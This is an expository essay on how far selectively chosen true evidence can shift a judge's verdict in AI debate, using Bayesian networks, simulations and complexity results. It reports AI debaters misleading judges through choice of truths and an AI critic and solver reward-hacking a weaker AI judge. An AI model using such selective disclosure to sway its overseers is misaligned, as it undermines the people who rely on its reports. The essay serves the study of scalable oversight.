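# How far selected true evidence can move a judge's verdict in debate, and how to detect the judge's errors

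## The problem: true statements, chosen by an interested party

Selective disclosure means telling a judge some true things while leaving out others. Trial lawyers do it as part of their job, and the rules against perjury do not prohibit it. It has also mattered to AI research since 2018, when researchers at OpenAI proposed supervising very capable AI systems by having two of them argue a question in front of a judge. An AI system that never states a falsehood can still choose which truths the judge sees. "Judge" here means whoever hears the evidence and decides, whether person or machine, and a "finding" is one true item of evidence that a debater may reveal or omit.

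*The Bottom Line*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), illustrates the problem with a parable. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one of them contains a diamond. Various signs help indicate which one. For example, boxes with diamonds carry a blue stamp more often than empty boxes do, and perhaps no diamond box is ever shiny. A "clever arguer" offers to work for whichever owner bids more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer first writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs that favour B (its blue stamp, its lighter weight and the shine on A) and leaves out those that favour A.

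Everything on the sheet can be true. But the arguer chose the conclusion before looking at any of the signs, so the conclusion "box B" is evidence only of which owner paid more. Yudkowsky contrasts the arguer with a "curious inquirer", who writes down all the signs first and then works out a probability, say 85% for box B. If the signs had been different, the inquirer would have written a different probability.

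In a companion essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky considers a buyer whose only information comes from the arguer. The buyer shouldn't ignore the arguer, because a blue stamp is evidence no matter who mentions it. But if the buyer takes each true statement at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can lead the buyer to any conclusion. The traditional remedy is to let the other owner hire an arguer too. Courts work on the theory that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased one, and that for each piece of evidence, one of them will have a motive to bring it up. Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as having one curious inquirer when there are two boxes, but he doubts that it works for questions with many sides. The theory also assumes that the hearing is long enough for all the evidence to come out.

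### Debate between AI systems

AI debate applies the same remedy to machines. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems see a question, each state an answer, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The aim is to supervise systems that know more than their judge. If one AI recommends Alaska for a vacation, the judge may not know whether a better answer exists, but the other AI has a reason to propose Bali because it is rewarded for winning. The first can reply that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point simple enough to check, rather than survey every destination. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game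 "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question.

That claim is about lies, but debaters who cannot lie can still choose which truths to present. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, leave lying out of their mathematical model because it is a bad move whenever an opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and punish it. Their debaters state only true facts about the world, yet some of the debates still end in a wrong answer. An opponent cannot refute a true statement, only answer it with other true statements, and the judge will consider only a limited number of those. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that newer debate protocols still let an honest debater choose which correct claims to make, how to word them and in what order to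 present them. They worry about what else a debater might convey to the judge while the verdict comes out right, but the same freedom can also change the verdict. Irving and colleagues had already noticed this in a small experiment with images, where debaters could not lie about a pixel but could pick pixels to fool the judge. Current language models are susceptible too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, got twelve of fourteen models to accept unsupported rumours more than 65% of the time by showing them truthful fragments.

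Researchers measure what the second debater contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser chooses all the evidence the judge sees. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compares the two using questions about short stories the judges had not read. Debaters who had read the story argued for one of two answers and could support their case with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges answered 84% of the questions correctly after a debate and 74% after a consultancy in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence obscure. Debate errors often involved omissions too, since in 46% of them the honest debater had missed an argument or a piece of evidence that would have helped. Michael and colleagues found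 no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 argued in place of humans.

AI debaters have improved much since then. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve with consultancy, where the AI argues without an opponent (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Having an opponent therefore seems to help, though a judge who is wrong more than 40% of the time is still a poor supervisor. Results were mixed when weaker AI models judged, and in some settings debate made them less accurate.

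### Odds, likelihood ratios and networks

None of these percentages show how far selection *could* have moved the judge. Estimating that requires a measure of each finding's weight as evidence.

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly somebody believes a claim. The odds on the claim are the probability for it divided by the probability against it, so a probability of 1/2 gives odds of 1 and a probability of 3/4 gives odds of 3. To get back from odds to a probability, divide the odds by the odds plus one. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a very short form, which Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, put in words:

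posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the finding, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. Mortera and Dawid note that forensic experts often report only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to whoever decides the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, likelihood ratios are now a common measure of the relevance of evidence at trial, though legal theorists have criticised the whole probabilistic approach since the early 1970s.

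Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of diamond boxes have a blue stamp and 20% of empty boxes do. The likelihood ratio of a stamp is then 80/20 = 4. Before seeing anything, the buyer gives box B a 1/2 probability of holding the diamond, which is odds of 1. If box B has a stamp, the odds become 1 × 4 = 4 and the probability becomes 4/5. Counting gives the same answer. In 200 such auctions, box B holds the diamond 100 times and has a stamp in 80 of those. It is empty the other 100 times and has a stamp in 20 of those. So box B has a stamp 100 times, and it holds the diamond in 80 of them.

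Suppose box B also has a scratch on its lid, and that 10% of diamond boxes and 20% of empty boxes have one. The likelihood ratio is 1/2, so the scratch counts against B. The odds fall from 4 to 2, and the probability falls from 4/5 to 2/3. An arguer working for the owner of B would mention the stamp and leave out the scratch, so a judge who considered only the stamp would put the probability at 4/5 instead of 2/3.

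It is often easier to add than to multiply. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale each independent finding adds or subtracts a fixed amount, namely the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. With logarithms to base 2 the stamp is worth +2 and the scratch −1, for a total of +1, which is odds of 2 again. Kovařík and Carey use this form for debates with independent evidence:

log-odds after the hearing = prior log-odds + the sum of the log likelihood ratios of the findings shown

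Findings with a positive term support the claim, those with a negative term count against it, and the size of the term is the strength of the finding.

"Independent" here means that once you know whether the box holds a diamond, learning about the stamp tells you nothing more about the scratch. Plenty of real evidence fails this condition. If two witnesses got their story from the same neighbour, either one's testimony is some evidence on its own, but the second adds almost nothing once the judge has heard the first. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would count the neighbour's story twice.

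A Bayesian network is a way of writing down such dependences. It is a directed graph with one node for each variable and arrows from some variables to others, never forming a loop. Each variable comes with a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents, meaning the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

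P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

When findings are independent given the claim, the network has one arrow from the claim to each finding. A claim and six yes-or-no findings then require only 13 numbers: one for the claim, and two for each finding (its probability if the claim is true and its probability if it is false). Without the network, they would require 127. For the two witnesses, the neighbour's story would be a separate node with an arrow to each witness. Kovařík and Carey suggest using such a network as the model of the world in a debate, with the debaters making claims about the values of its nodes, but they warn that Bayesian networks are hard to obtain and require a lot of computation.

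The arithmetic so far leaves out how the speaker chose what to report, and Yudkowsky's companion essay gives an example. A coin comes up heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, and the two cases are equally likely. Each head has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the heads-heavy coin, and each tail has a ratio of 1/2. Somebody flips the coin ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on the speaker's rule for choosing which flips to report. If the speaker picked those three flips before tossing, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the probability is 8/9. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 8/128 = 1/16 and the probability is 1/17.

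A judge who answers 8/9 in both cases shows selection neglect, which means updating on the revealed findings as if no interested party had chosen them. Kovařík and Carey assume that the judge in their model does this; how far people do the same is an empirical question. A selection-aware judge also draws conclusions from who chose the findings and from what nobody showed.

### Six findings

The judge's verdict is the probability the judge assigns to the disputed claim after the hearing or, when the case requires a yes or no, the decision made by comparing that probability with a threshold. The full-evidence verdict is the probability an ideal judge would reach after seeing every available finding. It can still favor the wrong answer, but no one could do better with the same findings, so it is the natural baseline for measuring the effect of selection. The reachable range runs from the lowest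 to the highest verdict that a permitted subset of the true findings can produce. Unless stated otherwise, the range is for a judge with selection neglect.

What is permitted depends mostly on the disclosure budget, the number of findings that may be revealed before the judge decides. In practice, this budget is often small. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater to quote 250 characters per turn, so a round of debate could reveal about 1.8% of an average story. Designers sometimes have good reason to set a low limit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI critic to argue against solutions to mathematics problems in front of a weaker AI judge. Without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favored longer objections. A cap of up to 150 words stopped this, but it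 also kept the critic from explaining its objections fully, even where more detail might have helped the judge.

A small case is enough to show how these quantities fit together. The prior probability of the claim is 1/2. There are six findings, independent given the claim, three on each side:

| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Log-odds (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| F1, for the claim | 8 | +3 |
| F2, for the claim | 2 | +1 |
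| F3, for the claim | 2 | +1 |
| G1, against the claim | 1/4 | −2 |
| G2, against the claim | 1/4 | −2 |
| G3, against the claim | 1/4 | −2 |

The likelihood ratios of the three findings for the claim multiply to 8 × 2 × 2 = 32, and those of the three against it multiply to 1/64. With prior odds of 1, the full-evidence odds are 32/64, or 1/2, so the full-evidence verdict is 1/3. In base-2 logs, the same calculation is 5 − 6 = −1. A judge who sees all six findings and accepts claims with a probability above 1/2 therefore rejects this one.

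Suppose instead that the judge sees only F1 and G1. The odds are 8 × 1/4 = 2 and the verdict is 2/3, so the judge accepts the claim. Both findings are true and one comes from each side, so a spectator might well call the hearing balanced. The judge also knows each likelihood ratio exactly and multiplies them correctly.

Anyone who means to rely on a judge in such a hearing needs to compute the range of verdicts that selected findings can produce for a given budget, and how much of that range remains when an opponent also chooses findings or the judge starts to wonder what was left out. These results hold for a judge who follows Bayes' rule. Anyone applying them also needs to check whether real judges, human or machine, behave enough like this ideal, since a judge who gives some kinds of finding too much weight could end up outside the computed range.

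The remaining job is to find the real judge's errors. The most important ones are systematic. They recur in the same direction, so they do not average out over cases, and debaters can learn to exploit them. Kenton and colleagues saw this in training without a critic, where the AI's solutions earned more and more reward from the judge while fewer of them were correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, has to assume that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. That assumption is hardest to test on questions to which nobody yet has the right answer, which is where debate would be most useful.

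## Computing the reachable range in a small network

With only a few findings, the surest way to get the reachable range is to go through every hearing a debater could arrange and write down the verdict each one would produce. The steps are:

1. Fix the Bayesian network, including its probability tables.
2. Pick the variable that stands for the disputed claim, and record the true value of every finding. If an alarm rang, the finding is "the alarm rang", and no debater may show anything else about the alarm.
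3. List the permitted subsets of findings, including the empty one. Six findings with no limit on disclosure make 2⁶ = 64 subsets. A budget of one finding leaves seven.
4. For each subset, compute the probability of the claim given the findings in it.
5. Note the lowest and highest of these probabilities and the subsets that produced them. Note also the full-evidence verdict.

Step 4 requires most of the computation. It takes every complete state of affairs that agrees with the findings shown and adds up the network's probabilities for these states in two totals, one for the states in which the claim is true and one for those in which it is false. The verdict is the first total divided by the sum of both. The totals include every possible value of the variables that nobody showed, because a judge with selection neglect treats those variables as merely unknown.

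*Sensitivity analyses*, part of a textbook on Bayesian networks in forensic science, describes "evidence sensitivity analysis", which measures how much support a given finding lends to a hypothesis and identifies which finding discriminates best between hypotheses. Computing the reachable range requires the same calculation for combinations of findings.

### Independent findings

When the findings are independent given the claim, there is no need to list the subsets. The findings nobody showed drop out of the sums in step 4, because the probabilities of their possible values add up to 1. What remains is the log-odds sum from the previous section, in which each finding adds a fixed amount, so a debater can decide about each one separately. The extremes come from showing every finding on one side and none on the other:

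highest log-odds = prior log-odds + the sum of all the positive terms

lowest log-odds = prior log-odds + the sum of all the negative terms

The width of the range is the sum of the absolute values of all the terms. On this scale, changing the prior shifts the range up or down without changing its width.

In the six-finding example, the prior log-odds are 0, the positive terms add up to +5, and the negative terms add up to −6. The odds can therefore range from 1/64 to 32, so the reachable range is 0.015 to 0.970. The full-evidence verdict is 1/3.

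A tight disclosure budget protects the judge less than one might expect. If the budget is *k* findings, a debater shows the *k* largest terms on the favoured side. With one finding, the best choice for the claim is F1, which gives 8/9, or 0.889, and the best choice against it is any of the three G findings, which gives 0.20. With two, the range is 0.059 to 0.941. Three findings are enough for the whole range, since neither side has more than three.

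Requiring the debater to show a minimum number of findings works better, though the improvement is less than one would hope. If the judge must see exactly five of the six, the range is 0.059 to 0.667. A debater who leaves out only G1 reaches 0.667 (odds of 2), and the judge accepts a claim that they would have rejected on the full evidence. Of the 64 possible subsets of the six findings, 22 produce a verdict above 1/2, 32 below 1/2, and ten exactly 1/2.

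### Findings that depend on one another

The closed form stops working once findings depend on each other. Nicholson and Korb's lecture slides, *Introduction to Bayesian Networks*, use a standard teaching example that is small enough to work through by hand. A house has a burglar alarm that also responds to minor earthquakes. A burglary has probability 0.01 and an earthquake has probability 0.02, and neither affects the other. The alarm rings with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 if only a burglary happens, 0.29 if only an earthquake happens, and 0.001 if neither happens.

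Suppose the alarm rang and there was an earthquake, and the disputed claim is that there was a burglary. A debater who shows only the alarm leaves the judge to average over the two possibilities for the earthquake:

P(alarm | burglary) = 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.94 = 0.9402

P(alarm | no burglary) = 0.02 × 0.29 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00678

The likelihood ratio of the alarm is 0.9402/0.00678, or about 139. The prior odds of a burglary are 1/99, so the posterior odds are about 1.4 and the verdict is 0.583. If the judge also learns of the earthquake, the probability of the alarm is 0.95 with a burglary and 0.29 without one. The likelihood ratio of the alarm falls to about 3.3, and the verdict is 0.032. Learning only of the earthquake leaves the verdict at 0.01, because earthquakes are equally likely whether or not there is a burglary.

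The reachable range is therefore 0.01 to 0.583, and the full-evidence verdict of 0.032 is near the bottom of it. The earthquake has a likelihood ratio of 1 if the judge has heard nothing else and about 1/42 if the judge already knows about the alarm. Nicholson and Korb call this pattern "explaining away". Once the common effect of two independent causes is known to have occurred, evidence for one cause counts against the other. The earthquake's weight as evidence therefore depends on what the judge has already seen, and no single number can express it.

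The full example has two neighbours who promise to phone the owner at work if they hear the alarm. John calls with probability 0.90 if it rings, and with probability 0.05 if it does not, since he sometimes mistakes a telephone for it. Mary likes loud music, so she calls with probability 0.70 if it rings and 0.01 if it does not. Suppose that both of them called, that there was an earthquake, and that nobody can report on the alarm directly. Three findings make eight subsets:

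| Findings shown | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|
| None | 0.010 |
| Earthquake | 0.010 |
| John's call | 0.133 |
| Mary's call | 0.312 |
| John's call and Mary's call | 0.557 |
| John's call and the earthquake | 0.028 |
| Mary's call and the earthquake | 0.031 |
| All three | 0.032 |

Taken alone, John's call has a likelihood ratio of about 15 and Mary's about 45. If the calls were independent, together they would bring the verdict to 0.87. They actually bring it to 0.557, because each call is evidence of a burglary only through the alarm, and John's call already makes the alarm fairly likely. After John's call, the likelihood ratio of Mary's call falls to about 8. If the judge also knows about the earthquake, it falls to 1.1, and Mary's call barely changes the verdict.

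This is a problem for anyone who wants to rank findings by importance and check whether a debater has shown the important ones. The earthquake would rank last because it doesn't change the probability on its own. But it is the one finding whose omission raises the probability from 0.032 to 0.557, and an opponent who knew the network would mention it immediately.

### Choosing findings and changing them

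Researchers more often use a second kind of enumeration, which computes the verdict for each way the findings could have turned out. Its results are easy to misread as a reachable range, which comes from varying which true findings the judge sees. The alarm and the earthquake give four cases. The probability of a burglary is 0.905 if the alarm rang and there was no earthquake, 0.032 if the alarm rang and there was one, and below 0.001 if the alarm did not ring, with or without an earthquake.

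If there was an earthquake, an honest debater cannot move the verdict to 0.905. The highest verdict the debater can reach is 0.583, by not mentioning the earthquake. That figure is a weighted average of 0.905 and 0.032, where the weight on 0.032 is the probability the judge assigns to an earthquake after hearing the alarm (about 37%). In general, a verdict on partial evidence is a weighted average of the verdicts for all the ways the missing findings could have turned out. The range from varying every finding therefore always contains the reachable range, but it may be much wider.

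The difference matters for reading *Casing the Joint* (van Leeuwen and Hampson, 2026), which builds a Bayesian network of a real Dutch criminal case. The defendant was accused of robbing a supermarket at gunpoint with his face covered. The prosecution's evidence was that his phone signal was near the scene, a car like his appeared on the security footage, his gait was similar to the robber's, and a witness, W1, said the robber was her former partner. The defence pointed out that one witness had seen a neck tattoo and the defendant doesn't have one, that the car is a common one, and that witnesses described a silver gun while his is gold. He said he had been at home and then at work, and his phone records supported this.

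The network has 51 nodes and 67 arrows. Of these nodes, 23 are items of evidence, 13 are hypotheses and 15 represent the reliability of evidence. Few of the probabilities come from data, so the two modellers estimated most of them together. They first calculated the likelihood ratio for guilt of each item alone. Four items favour the defendant, but only the phone signal at work, with a ratio of 0.23, does so by much. Ten favour the prosecution, including the gait, with a ratio of 90. Their ratios range from 6 for W1's recognition of the robber's accent to 141 for W1's identification of the man himself.

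Next, van Leeuwen and Hampson added the evidence in roughly the order it emerged and noted the probability of guilt as they went. They started with a probability of 0.0001, based on a rough count of gun-owning men in the area.

| Stage | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.0001 |
| After the early witness statements | below 0.01 |
| After the gait evidence | 0.32 |
| After the rest of the prosecution's evidence to that point | 0.94 |
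| After the defence's evidence | 0.78 |
| After W1's identification | 0.998 |

Each row gives the verdict of a judge who stops listening at that point. With a conviction threshold of 0.9, for instance, the judge would convict if they stopped after the prosecution's evidence, acquit if they stopped after the defence's, and convict if they stopped after W1's identification. The final probability would be the same in any order, but the intermediate ones depend on which evidence came first. Van Leeuwen and Hampson used the order of the investigation, so nobody chose it to mislead. A debater who could choose the order and influence when the hearing ended could do at least as well as the most favourable row.

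The running totals also show how strongly the findings overlap. The make of the car has a ratio of 7 or 8 by itself and raised the probability of guilt from 0.73 to 0.87. The car's specific characteristics (ratio 12) and a second witness's description of it (ratio 14) then raised it only to 0.89. Together, those two findings multiplied the odds by about 1.2, whereas independent findings with the same ratios would have multiplied them by 168. Changing the order made little difference to this pattern, and whichever car finding came first accounted for most of the increase. If every finding in the case were independent, the ratios would multiply to odds of more than ten million to one on guilt, compared with the network's final odds of about 500 to one.

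Their third calculation, the enumeration, left out the gun evidence, which had a combined likelihood ratio of 1, and computed the probability of guilt for all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations of the other 16 findings. With fewer than six findings in the prosecution's favour, the probability was always near 0. With seven to twelve, it could be almost anything, depending on which findings they were. With thirteen, it could still be as low as 0.2, and with fourteen or more it was always above 0.8. Because the enumeration varies the findings themselves, it does not show how far a lawyer could have moved the court by leaving out some of the evidence that existed. A range from nearly 0 to nearly 1 is also too wide to be a useful outer limit on that effect.

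One result of Van Leeuwen and Hampson's enumeration does carry over. They found two sets of six findings that keep the probability of guilt at 0.5 or more however the other ten turn out. Both sets contain the gait, the movement, the general description, W1's identification and the phone signal near the scene. The sixth finding is either W1's recognition of the accent or the absence of a phone signal at work. A verdict on partial evidence is an average over the possible results of the missing findings, so once a judge has seen either set, the verdict cannot fall below 0.5, whichever other findings a debater adds. If the network were right, a judge with a threshold of 0.5 could safely stop after seeing either set.

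Van Leeuwen and Hampson considered both sets too weak to justify such a conclusion, since the probability would stay above 0.5 even if the car did not match and a witness had seen a tattoo. The individual ratios had already looked suspicious. The gun evidence had no effect. The testimony about a tattoo had a ratio of 0.96, although anyone who believed that witness would have to rule the defendant out. W1's identification was the strongest item in the network, although she recognised her former partner only after hearing who the defendant was. The weakness of the car evidence showed up only in the enumeration. Van Leeuwen and Hampson concede that the error could be in their intuitions rather than in the network, since people reason badly about probabilities and the network at least combines its numbers correctly.

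Errors like these carry over into the reachable range. A defence lawyer who showed this network's ideal judge the tattoo testimony would gain almost nothing, and one who hid W1's identification would gain a great deal. Better tables could change both effects, and with them the verdicts at the ends of the range. The arithmetic is exact for a given network, but the range is only as reliable as that network. Each additional finding also doubles the number of cases, which limits how many findings the method can handle in practice.

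### Groups that share only part of the evidence

A computed range shows what a debater could achieve by choosing evidence perfectly, and simulations can show the effect of simpler ways of choosing evidence. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, introduced NormAN, a program for running such simulations. It starts from a Bayesian network, sets the claim to true or false, and draws a true or false value for each finding using the finding's probability given the claim. Simulated agents learn some of the findings and pass them on, one at a time, to their neighbours in a social network. The agents all know the correct Bayesian network, apply Bayes' rule to it, never forget a finding and never count one twice. They cannot lie, but they show selection neglect.

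Assaad and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which finding to share. Under the random rule, an agent picks at random from the findings it knows. Under the recency rule, it usually shares the one it heard last. Under the impact rule, it shares the finding that, taken alone, would move a belief furthest from the prior in the direction the agent currently favours. In sample runs with 50 agents who could all talk to one another, everyone reached the same belief under the first two rules, but agents ended with a range of beliefs under the impact rule. An agent that has shared its highest-impact finding has nothing new to share unless it learns a stronger one or changes its mind, so the weaker findings stop circulating.

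Assaad and Hahn (2024) measured the size of the effect in *Rational Polarization*. They used sets of ten independent findings and a prior of 0.5. In the most evenly balanced set, five findings supported the claim and five opposed it. A judge who saw only one of these findings would reach a verdict between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on the finding. In five other sets, they raised all the likelihood ratios, so the verdict on the full evidence rose in stages from 0.5 to 0.99. They gave each finding to one randomly chosen agent out of 50, varied how many neighbours each agent had, and ran every combination 100 times until beliefs settled.

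With random or recency sharing, every agent in a connected group reached the full-evidence verdict in every run. With impact sharing, the outcome depended on the evidence and the number of neighbours. In the worst case, with balanced evidence and two neighbours each, agents' beliefs were typically 0.32 from the group average (a root mean square, which can be at most 0.5), and the highest and lowest beliefs were 0.9 apart. A judge who had seen only the strongest finding for the claim would be 0.8 away from one who had seen only the strongest finding against it, so the most extreme agents must have held several findings on the same side. With nearly conclusive evidence and 48 neighbours each, the typical distance from the group average was 0.01.

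Each agent in these simulations passed on what it considered its best evidence, which Assaad and Hahn argue is a reasonable policy when talking and listening take time and effort. No agent meant to mislead, but for a judge the result is much the same as with advocacy.

An advocate with a fixed number of findings can produce less confidence when a dispute has many possible answers, though the findings may still be enough to make a wrong answer the most probable. Assaad (2025), in *Multi-Option Polarization*, gave 50 agents five findings each, drawn at random from a pool of 50. He set the probabilities so that a finding for one option always doubles its odds against any rival. As the number of options grew, agents disagreed more about which was the most probable, but their beliefs became less extreme. With the same doubling, if all options start equally probable, five findings that all favour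 one option raise its probability to 0.97 when there are two options, 0.94 when there are three, and 0.82 when there are eight.

*Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) models the methods that tobacco companies used to cast doubt on the harm of smoking, including deliberate selection of evidence. In a community of 30 agents, a quarter work for an industry. They know from the start which true findings point the wrong way, and they share only those. The other agents share at random and slowly discover the remaining evidence. The network has nine findings, three of which neither support nor undermine the claim on their own. Schöppl measured the community's error as the typical distance between its members' beliefs and the full-evidence verdict.

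The industry agents roughly doubled that error between steps 10 and 50 of the simulation. This average includes the runs, about a fifth of the total, in which no finding happened to be misleading and the industry had nothing to share. But it also includes the industry agents' own beliefs, so it doesn't cleanly measure the harm to everyone else. In one sample run, the claim was true and the full-evidence verdict was about 0.89, but two of the nine findings were misleading. The industry agents spread those two, and for a while the whole community agreed on the wrong answer.

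The error later declined because the number of findings was finite and the other agents kept looking. Even the industry agents helped in the long run, since the findings they spread were true and the community needed them to reach the full-evidence verdict. For this reason, Schöppl regards the model as a best case. A court or a debate that stops at a fixed time cannot rely on this later decline.

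A milder strategy in the same study, steering research towards questions with little expected value, raised the error by less but filled the discussion with uninformative findings. Hahn, Assaad and Schöppl (2025), in *Flooding the Zone*, isolated the effect of such findings by adding up to 90 irrelevant items to ten useful ones. The time until every agent had all ten useful findings rose in proportion to the number of items added. When Hahn and colleagues stopped the discussion after 50 steps, beliefs were less accurate the more irrelevant items there had been. An irrelevant item has a likelihood ratio of 1 whatever else the judge knows, so it does not move an ideal judge's verdict, but under a disclosure budget it takes the place of a finding that would have moved it.

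Both the impact rule and Schöppl's industry agents rate each finding by its effect in isolation. In the burglary example, an agent using either method would see no use in the earthquake, so it would neither mention it nor deliberately hide it. Debaters who understand how findings interact could mislead the judge more than these simulations show, and computing their best selection requires searching over combinations of findings.

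## Finding the extreme verdicts when there are too many subsets to list

Checking every subset is practical for 16 findings, but 40 findings have about a trillion subsets, and 100 have about 10³⁰. A small disclosure budget reduces the number of options. A debater who may show at most three of 100 findings has only 166,751, but with a budget of ten there are about 19 trillion. When the findings are independent, the debater can skip the search and show everything on one side. No such shortcut works in general for dependent findings, for reasons that come from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the work they require.

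### Easy to check, hard to find

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) turns the debater's task into the yes-or-no problem of whether some subset of the findings lifts the verdict to a given threshold. Each possible world has a probability, and the claim is true in some worlds and false in the others. Each finding rules out the worlds incompatible with it. The verdict is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to worlds where the claim is true. Solving the problem for every threshold would give the highest reachable verdict, and doing the same for the opposite claim would give the lowest.

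Wojtowicz proved that this problem is NP-complete. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P contains those that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. If persuasion is such a problem, an advocate may need a long search to find a convincing selection, but a judge can quickly work out what it implies once the advocate presents it. Wojtowicz suggests that this is why law and advertising employ so many skilled people, and why people accept arguments that they could have assembled themselves from public information.

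Half of the theorem is simple to prove, because a proposed subset can be checked by crossing out the worlds it rules out, adding up the probabilities of the rest and dividing. The other half needs a reduction, a recipe that turns any case of a problem already known to be hard into a case of persuasion with the same answer. Wojtowicz used exact cover, the problem of deciding whether one can pick sets from a collection so that every element belongs to exactly one picked set. His reduction always produced persuasion problems with a threshold of 1, so the debater had to make the judge certain.

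Grastien (2025) pointed out in *Complexity Results of Persuasion* that this recipe cannot be right. True findings never rule out the actual world, and each additional finding can only rule out more of the other worlds. If some subset leaves only worlds in which the claim is true, then so does the full set. A debater who wants certainty can therefore reveal everything and see whether the verdict is 1, without searching. If the recipe worked, this check would solve exact cover in polynomial time and prove that P equals NP.

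Wojtowicz's construction mistakenly tests whether the picked sets have an element common to all of them, when an exact cover requires that no two of them share an element. For example, no element is in all three of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, and together they cover 1, 2 and 3, so the construction outputs yes. But there is no exact cover, because any two of these sets overlap and no single one covers all three elements.

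Grastien's argument also implies that true findings cannot make an ideal judge certain of a false claim, because they never rule out the actual world. The argument does not exclude a verdict of 0.999 in favor of the false claim.

The faulty proof is in the 2024 conference version of Wojtowicz's paper. Wojtowicz posted a revision in September 2025, after Grastien's note had appeared. The revision's abstract still describes a proof of hardness, and the public listing has no mention of a correction. Grastien found a reduction that works, so the theorem is true.

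### The new reduction

Grastien's reduction also starts from exact cover, but its threshold is below 1. A small case shows the idea. The elements are 1, 2 and 3, and the sets are A = {1, 2}, B = {3} and C = {2, 3}. There is one finding for each set. The worlds have the following weights, which become probabilities when divided by their total of 105:

- Two permanent worlds weigh 35 each, and no finding rules them out. The claim is true in one and false in the other.
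- Each element has a world of weight 10 in which the claim is false. A finding rules out the worlds of all the elements in its set.
- Each membership of an element in a set has a world of weight 1 in which the claim is true. There are five memberships here, and a finding rules out those of its own set.

Each finding therefore helps the debater by removing high-weight worlds that count against the claim, though it also removes a few low-weight worlds that count for it.

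| Findings shown | Weight for the claim | Weight against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 65 | 0.381 |
| A | 38 | 45 | 0.458 |
| B | 39 | 55 | 0.415 |
| C | 38 | 45 | 0.458 |
| A and B | 37 | 35 | 0.514 |
| A and C | 36 | 35 | 0.507 |
| B and C | 37 | 45 | 0.451 |
| A, B and C | 35 | 35 | 0.500 |

If any element's world survives, the weight against the claim is at least 45 and the weight for it is at most 40, so the verdict is below 1/2. The debater must therefore cover every element. That takes at least three memberships, one for each element, and exactly three only if no element is covered twice. The verdict can reach 37/72, or about 0.514, only through an exact cover, which here is A with B. If the threshold is set at 37/72, the two problems have the same answer.

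The general version has *n* elements and *m* memberships. Each permanent world has probability 1/3, each membership's world has probability 1/(3*m*(1 + 2*n*)), and each element's world is 2*m* times as probable as a membership's world. A fast method for persuasion would therefore solve exact cover quickly too. Since a proposed solution is also easy to check, persuasion is NP-complete when the threshold can take any value.

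### When the findings sit in a Bayesian network

The check is easy only because the problem lists every world. A network of 51 yes-or-no variables, the size of van Leeuwen and Hampson's, has more than two quadrillion worlds, though its tables may fit on a few pages. If the problem gives only the network, computing the verdict for even one subset may require summing over an enormous number of worlds.

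*Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) describes how to turn any logical formula into a network. Each variable in the formula becomes a fair coin, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a node with the matching truth table. The probability that the last node is true equals the fraction of coin outcomes that satisfy the formula. Deciding whether more than half of the outcomes satisfy it is the standard example of a complete problem for the class PP, which contains NP and which researchers believe to be harder. Problems in PP involve adding up a huge number of cases rather than finding one good case, as in NP.

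The debater's problem in a network combines both difficulties, so it belongs to a still larger class called NP^PP. Problems in this class could be solved by guessing a candidate and then checking it with an imaginary device that solves any PP problem in one step. Here the candidate is a subset of findings, and the device checks whether the verdict reaches the threshold.

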